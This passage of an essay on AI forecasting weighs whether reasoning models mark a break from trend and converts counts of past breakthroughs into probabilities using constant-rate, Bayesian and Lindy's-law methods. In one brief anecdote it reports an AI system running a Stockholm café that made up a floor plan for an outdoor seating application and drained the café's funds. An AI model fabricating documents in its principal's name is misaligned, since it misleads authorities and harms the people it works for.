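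Neither record can establish a break. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles chosen because models could not yet do them, so its scores had to start near zero. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success doubled about every eleven weeks. If they had always doubled at that pace, the best system a year before the index appeared would have completed about one project in a thousand, and a researcher testing it on a few hundred projects would probably have recorded no successes. The scores would look the same whether progress had just accelerated or had been equally fast for years.

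Test conditions can also change scores substantially. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

The mathematical results are harder to dismiss as products of a new test, because the problems were old and people had tried to solve them. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin noted that the model laboriously combined known ideas, and that few mathematicians had tried to disprove the conjecture. In July he was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics.

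In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote in a November post that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the 1970s.

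On a chart of famous problems solved per year, 2026 would be an extraordinary jump. But a proof counts only if every step is correct, so steady improvement in reliability can produce no famous theorems for years and then several at once. If a proof needs 200 steps and the model can't correct its mistakes, it succeeds 2% of the time at 98% reliability per step and 82% of the time at 99.9%. Real models check their work and try again, but a small gain in reliability can still greatly increase how often they succeed.

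OpenAI's October release is consistent with this pattern. Its model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and made progress on roughly 9% of them. One would expect this mix of successes and failures when a rising ability passes the difficulty of one problem after another. That doesn't rule out a speed-up in the underlying ability. To detect one, researchers would need to run models from 2023, 2024 and 2025 on the same 4,000 problems and count partial progress as well as complete proofs.

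### Whether the gains reach untidy work

The case for reasoning models as a break from trend is weakest on breadth. Most of the measured acceleration comes from mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on work its employees do. None met the standard it would expect of an employee, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

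In a more concrete case, an AI system called Mona hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and ordered supplies for a café in Stockholm. It also bought 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them, and made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin considered it a partial success that the café ran at all, since earlier systems would have lost track of what they were doing.

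Progress on untidy work may have accelerated even though scores remain low, because a skill can improve quickly from a very low level and still be poor. Wiblin knew of no measure that could show whether the gap between performance on tidy and untidy work was growing or shrinking, which he considered one of the most important open questions. The Remote Labor Index may be the best evidence that the gap is shrinking, because its projects come from real clients, but a freelance project with a written brief is still far tidier than running a business.

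### Above trend, or a break

In September 2025, Greenblatt described reasoning models as "somewhat above trend", which was fair given the evidence at the time. Data since then suggest the phrase was too weak. Over fifteen months, progress on his preferred measure exceeded his forecast by between a fifth and a third. A doubling time of 110 days, compared with 210 days on the older trend, nearly halves the time needed to reach any future level. Epoch AI's index is almost three years ahead of its old trend. More than two years after the first reasoning models, neither measure has returned to its earlier path.

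On software and mathematics, reasoning models now roughly meet the tests of size and persistence. They do less well on robustness, because changing METR's task set or the starting date of Epoch AI's trend makes the effect noticeably smaller. Extra spending explains part of the gain but probably not most of it. Two forecasters who followed the field closely underestimated progress, though not by a huge margin. For AI as a whole, the case remains unproven, because nobody has a long record of performance on work that computers can't grade.

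It is also getting harder to say what the break would be, because o1's training method, larger models such as Mythos, and AI's growing role in research overlap. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic started a year after that training method was introduced. Until the data can separate this acceleration from the effect of reasoning models, counting them as a third and a fourth break could mean counting the same break twice.

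Greenblatt does not appear to have revised his count in 2026. He did change his forecasts, as his April estimate for full automation showed, but he still underestimated what came. By Mowshowitz's account, he had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. His count, however, included only massive breakthroughs, and a trend can also steepen because many people make good use of several smaller ones. The change since 2024 is a serious candidate if a break is any lasting departure from trend, but the evidence is much weaker if a break must also come from a single breakthrough, as AlexNet's did.

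## From a count of breaks to a yearly probability

Whether or not the change since 2024 turns out to be a third break, a forecaster has to convert the count into a probability to use it in a forecast. In a footnote to his original remark, Greenblatt treated two breaks in about twenty years as a rate of roughly one every ten years. He wasn't very confident in this and thought one every twenty years or one every seven could also be reasonable. He gave no reasons for those alternatives, but they are about the rates that one or three breaks in twenty years would give.

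### A constant rate

The simplest assumption is that breaks arrive at random at a steady average rate of r per year, regardless of how long ago the last one was. The chance of at least one break in the next t years is then:

chance = 1 − e^(−rt)

Here e is about 2.718, and e^(−rt) is the chance of no break in t years. At one break per ten years, r is 0.1, so the chance of three years without a break is e^(−0.3), or 74%, and the chance of at least one break is 26%.

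| Average rate | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per 20 years | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| One per 10 years | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| One per 7 years | 13% | 35% | 76% |

At all three rates, a break within three years is unlikely, but the probability is far from negligible. Greenblatt gave this as one reason he did not assign a very low probability to full automation of AI research within a few years. The choice of rate matters more over ten years, because a break is less likely than not at the lowest rate and quite likely at the highest.

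### How little two events establish

Two events are very little data for estimating a rate. A Bayesian calculation shows how little. It starts with a prior, which is a spread of possible rates weighted by how plausible each one is before looking at the record, and then gives more weight to the rates that fit the record better. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone with little other information. With S breaks in T years, it gives:

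chance of a break within t years = 1 − (1 + t ÷ T)^−(S + ½)

For two breaks in twenty years, the 90% range for the rate runs from one per 35 years to one per 3.6 years, nearly a tenfold difference. Only about half of the probability lies between Greenblatt's low and high rates, so his range is narrower than the count alone justifies.

| Breaks counted in 20 years | Chance of another within 3 years |
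| --- | --- |
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 47% |

Counting generative pretraining as a break therefore raises the probability of a break over three years by about ten percentage points. Someone who can't decide between one break and two can average the two results, which gives 24%.

The prior also matters when there are so few events. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) tries to fix a problem with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The paper's example is a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If a forecaster treats the decade as a single trial, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade. Treating the same ten years as ten yearly trials lowers the chance to 52%.

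Their replacement doesn't depend on how the time is divided. For a period chosen in advance, it is the formula above with an exponent of S + 1, which raises the three-year chance after two breaks in twenty years from 29% to 34%. The extra 1 is an imaginary event, without which the chance would be 24%. They added it partly so that the formula would still work when nothing had happened yet.

Sevilla and Erdil also dealt with a form of hindsight that applies to AlexNet. If a forecaster starts the record in 2012 because AlexNet appeared then, the record is certain to contain at least one break, so that break is no evidence about the rate. They would leave it out of the count. For the fourteen years from AlexNet to the end of 2026, their formula gives a 32% chance of a new break within three years if the forecaster leaves AlexNet out, and 44% if the forecaster wrongly counts both candidates.

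Greenblatt's window of about twenty years starts well before AlexNet, so this correction doesn't fully apply to him. But his choice of window still affects the result. If AI had no massive break between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, he could just as well have counted two breaks in forty years, and the Jeffreys calculation would have given 17%.

Hindsight also affects which advances make the list. People remember AlexNet and GPT-1 because today's AI descends from them, and a forecaster who sets the bar for "massive" just low enough to include both has partly chosen the count in advance. But recent breaks are probably undercounted, because one that began a year or two ago may not be recognisable yet.

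A forecaster with relevant background knowledge can use it to choose a better prior. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains Tom Davidson's method for doing this, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing human-level AI. A similar method for breaks would need a comparable class of events. The obvious class is large discontinuities in technological trends, which AI Impacts found occur roughly once per thousand years in the average trend. Treating that as one imaginary break in a thousand years and adding the two actual AI breaks in twenty years gives three in 1,020 years, or one per 340 years. But the class is a poor fit, because those discontinuities were far larger than a break needs to be to make an AI forecast wrong.

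### Lindy's law

Alexander used a different method in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If a years have passed since the last new paradigm, the chance of another within t years is:

chance = t ÷ (a + t)

He counted nine years from the transformer to 2026, which gives an even chance of a comparable advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. He dated deep learning to 2010, sixteen years before 2026, which gives an even chance of an advance that large within sixteen more years and a 25% chance within about five.

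The rule follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one paradigm and the next. This gives a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter of the gap. If it does, the nine years since the transformer make up at least three-quarters of the gap, so the gap is at most twelve years long and the next paradigm is at most three years away.

Lindy's law is closer to the constant-rate method than it looks, because Sevilla and Erdil's formula becomes Lindy's law when the record starts with a break and contains no others. Here the rate may well be constant, but the forecaster doesn't know what it is and has only one event to estimate it from. Each further year without a break is then evidence that the rate is low, so the chance of a break in the next three years falls as the wait grows, whereas it would stay the same if the rate were known.

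The two methods also differ on very long waits. Lindy's law gives a 10% chance that the next paradigm takes more than 81 years, while a known constant rate with the same nine-year median gives 0.2%. They differ less on short waits. The chance of a new paradigm within three years is 25% under Lindy's law and 21% under the constant rate.

The weakness of Lindy's law here is that its result depends entirely on the date of the last break. The table shows the result in December 2026 for four candidates for that break.

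| Last break | Years since | Chance of another within 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 14 | 18% |
| The transformer | 9 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 6.5 | 32% |
| The first reasoning model | 2.25 | 57% |

The last figure is probably much too high. Sevilla and Erdil warned against using their formula when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast, and here the observed period, two and a quarter years, is already shorter than the three-year forecast. One year after any break, Lindy's law would give a 75% chance of another within three years.

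In 2022, Wentworth reasoned instead from a regular schedule. He noted that about five years had separated deep learning from the transformer and that another five had passed since, so a simple extrapolation suggested that the next shift was due. If one or two more years passed without one, he planned to conclude that it would take much longer. On such a schedule, the chance of a break rises with the wait until the wait is long enough to cast doubt on the schedule. Two or three events are too few to show whether breaks in AI follow a schedule, a constant rate or something else.

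AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development, applies a version of Lindy's law to trends instead of breakthroughs. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Greenblatt calculated for Redwood Research that the trend in time horizon was 6.75 years old in November 2025 if it began with GPT-2, or 3.5 years old if it began with GPT-3.5. Under Lindy's law, its chance of ending within the next three years would have been 31% or 46%, respectively. A trend can also end in a slowdown, so these figures are not the chance of a breakthrough.

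### More researchers and harder problems

All of these calculations treat a year of AI research in 2026 like a year in 2008, although the field is now far larger. An alternative is to assume that breaks depend on how much research is done, not on how many years pass.

Suppose research effort had grown by 20% a year for twenty years and kept growing at that pace. The next three years would then contain about three-quarters as much research as the previous twenty. If each unit of research were as likely to produce a break as before, two past breaks would imply 1.5 more in the next three years, and a 78% chance of at least one.

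The history fits this poorly. With the same growth rate, only about a quarter of the research between 2005 and 2025 had been done by the time GPT-1 came out in June 2018, yet both of Greenblatt's breaks had begun by then. If every unit of research were equally likely to produce a break, the chance of both falling that early would be 6%. This is weak evidence, since it comes from two events and an invented growth rate, but it suggests that breaks have become harder to find, or that people have not yet recognised the later ones.

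Other fields show a similar pattern. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the regular doubling in the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *How AI could slow scientific progress* notes that the seven largest funders of research quadrupled their spending between 2000 and 2021, but argues that this does not necessarily mean faster progress, because many papers make only minor improvements.

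Alexander thought that growing numbers of researchers usually offset the increasing difficulty of research, so the time between major advances stays about the same. If so, a constant yearly rate is a reasonable approximation. He expected advances in AI to come faster than this because the field's workforce has grown unusually fast and AI systems will add to it. He therefore treated Lindy's law as an upper bound on the likely wait.

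### Whether a larger field has smaller surprises

Greenblatt thought growth in the field would make massive breaks rarer. In a footnote to his November 2025 post for Redwood Research, he cited the law of large numbers, under which the average of many independent results varies less than the average of a few.

If a field's yearly progress is the sum of 100 independent advances of broadly similar size, luck might typically move the total by 10%. With 10,000 such advances, the typical deviation is 1%. A year with 50% more progress than usual would be very unlikely in the smaller field and practically impossible in the larger one.

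But he added that research results may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few advances are far larger than the rest. If the chance that an advance exceeds size x falls as x^(−α), then the smaller α is, the more common giant advances are and the less a larger field smooths them out.

| Sizes of advances | Reduction in relative deviations if the field grows 100-fold |
| --- | --- |
| Broadly similar | 10-fold |
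| Heavy-tailed, α = 1.5 | 4.6-fold |
| Heavy-tailed, α = 1.1 | 1.5-fold |

If α is 1 or less, growth doesn't smooth progress at all. Nobody has measured α for advances in AI, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two advances produced most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. That estimate is uncertain, but it points towards a heavy tail. Advances in AI are also not very independent. When one team publishes a much better method, other companies copy it, and the whole field moves at once.

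A faster trend makes breaks rarer in one way, because an advance of a given size then equals fewer years of progress. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a sudden thousandfold gain equals about five years of progress. If it grows tenfold a year, the same gain equals three. An advance that would once have been clearly massive could now be borderline.

On balance, Greenblatt's argument is a good reason not to raise the rate in proportion to the number of researchers, but a weak reason to put it far below one break every ten years.

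### Help from AI

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which should bring the next break closer. The effect is hard to estimate because faster coding doesn't speed up every part of research equally. Researchers still have to choose what to try, and they need computing power to try it. Greenblatt estimated in November 2025 that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, overall progress might be only about 70% faster. If breaks became more frequent by the same proportion, a rate of one per ten years would become about one per six, and the chance of a break within three years would rise from 26% to 40%.

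He explained for Redwood Research that by April 2026 he expected faster progress that year than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful to researchers than he had anticipated. He had previously expected a slight slowdown. His forecast was about the ordinary pace of progress, though, and a break might depend more on an unusual idea than on running more experiments.

The effect is easy to exaggerate. The AI Futures Project found that it had left diminishing returns out of its previous model. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, the growth rate of software efficiency would also permanently double, even though each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The project corrected this and lowered its estimates of how much early AI systems would help, which moved the model's median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers about two years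 later. Accounting for the computing power needed for experiments moved the date about another year later.

In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the speed-up from AI improving AI one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He thought it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or become extremely fast, and he doubted that anyone knew which.

There is also a risk of circular reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, expects paradigm shifts to follow soon after automation greatly accelerates AI research. He may be right, but those shifts would come too late to explain how AI became able to automate the research. A forecaster who relies on a break to reach full automation should count only the help that AI can give before full automation.

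### Breakthroughs that take years to scale

A breakthrough doesn't necessarily produce a sudden jump in what AI can do. Greenblatt expected the effects of large ones to arrive gradually as researchers refined them and learned how to use them. He thought the next might well involve a new type of training that required companies to collect new kinds of data. If an advance adds three extra years of progress over a three-year period, progress runs at twice its usual pace during that time instead of jumping. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, he described researchers' habit of stopping once they beat a benchmark record, which can spread the gains out further.

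The delay may be shrinking. Alexander counted five years from the transformer to ChatGPT, and thought developers had spent most of that time scaling up. Companies already have the computing power, so a laboratory willing to bet on a paradigm discovered in 2030 could quickly train a very large model with it, although collecting new data could still take time.

If breakthroughs arrive at a steady rate and all take two years to scale, their effects arrive at the same rate, two years later. At one per ten years, the chance of seeing an effect within a three-year forecast is therefore still 26%. Someone may already have published the idea behind the next one, as Google's researchers had published the transformer three years before GPT-3. Counting only ideas that nobody has had yet would cut the chance to 10%, because a new idea would have to arrive in the first year to have an effect within the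 forecast. That lower figure makes sense only for a forecaster who has good reason to think that none of the existing ideas is the next transformer.

### What other forecasters have estimated

Few forecasters have published a probability for a break itself. The AI Futures Project's model mainly extends the trend in time horizon, with adjustments for computing power, researchers and AI's help with research. In the project's December 2025 discussion, Kokotajlo asked whether the model should instead treat new paradigms as "a % chance per year of changing the slope", but he gave no figure there.

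The project's later updates also forecast automation rather than breaks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Another update later that year reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. A forecaster who expects no new break could still reach such dates by assuming that the current trend is steep enough or will steepen as AI helps with research.

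In an online discussion in 2025, Kokotajlo suggested a chance of perhaps 8% a year of a breakthrough that, once developers had scaled it up, would lead within a year or two to AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Over three years that comes to 22%, which is close to Greenblatt's 26% but for a much narrower event. If massive breaks happen once every ten years, the chance of one is only about 10% a year, so Kokotajlo's 8% would require most of them to lead to AI that good at programming. Kokotajlo may instead have expected breaks to be more common.

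### A break may not be enough

Greenblatt kept these two questions apart. He wrote that a massive breakthrough would not necessarily be enough for full automation of AI research, though it would make automation much more likely. For a forecast, the two can be combined like this:

P(automation) = P(break) × P(automation if there is a break) + P(no break) × P(automation if there is not)

Suppose there is a 29% chance of a break within three years, and the chance of full automation is 35% with a break and 7% without one. The overall chance of full automation is then about 15%. The 35% and 7% are invented, chosen so that the result roughly matches the probability Greenblatt assigned in August 2025 to full automation by the start of 2029.

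| Breaks counted in 20 years | Chance of a break within 3 years | Chance of full automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19% | 12% |
| 2 | 29% | 15% |
| 3 | 39% | 18% |

On these assumptions, counting pretraining as a break changes the automation forecast by about three percentage points. Doubling the chance that a break is enough to automate AI research, from 35% to 70%, would raise the forecast from 15% to 25%. That chance matters more than the count of breaks, and the historical record is almost no help in estimating it. AlexNet and GPT-3 both left AI a long way from automating research, but a break of the same size now would start from much stronger systems, much closer to that goal.
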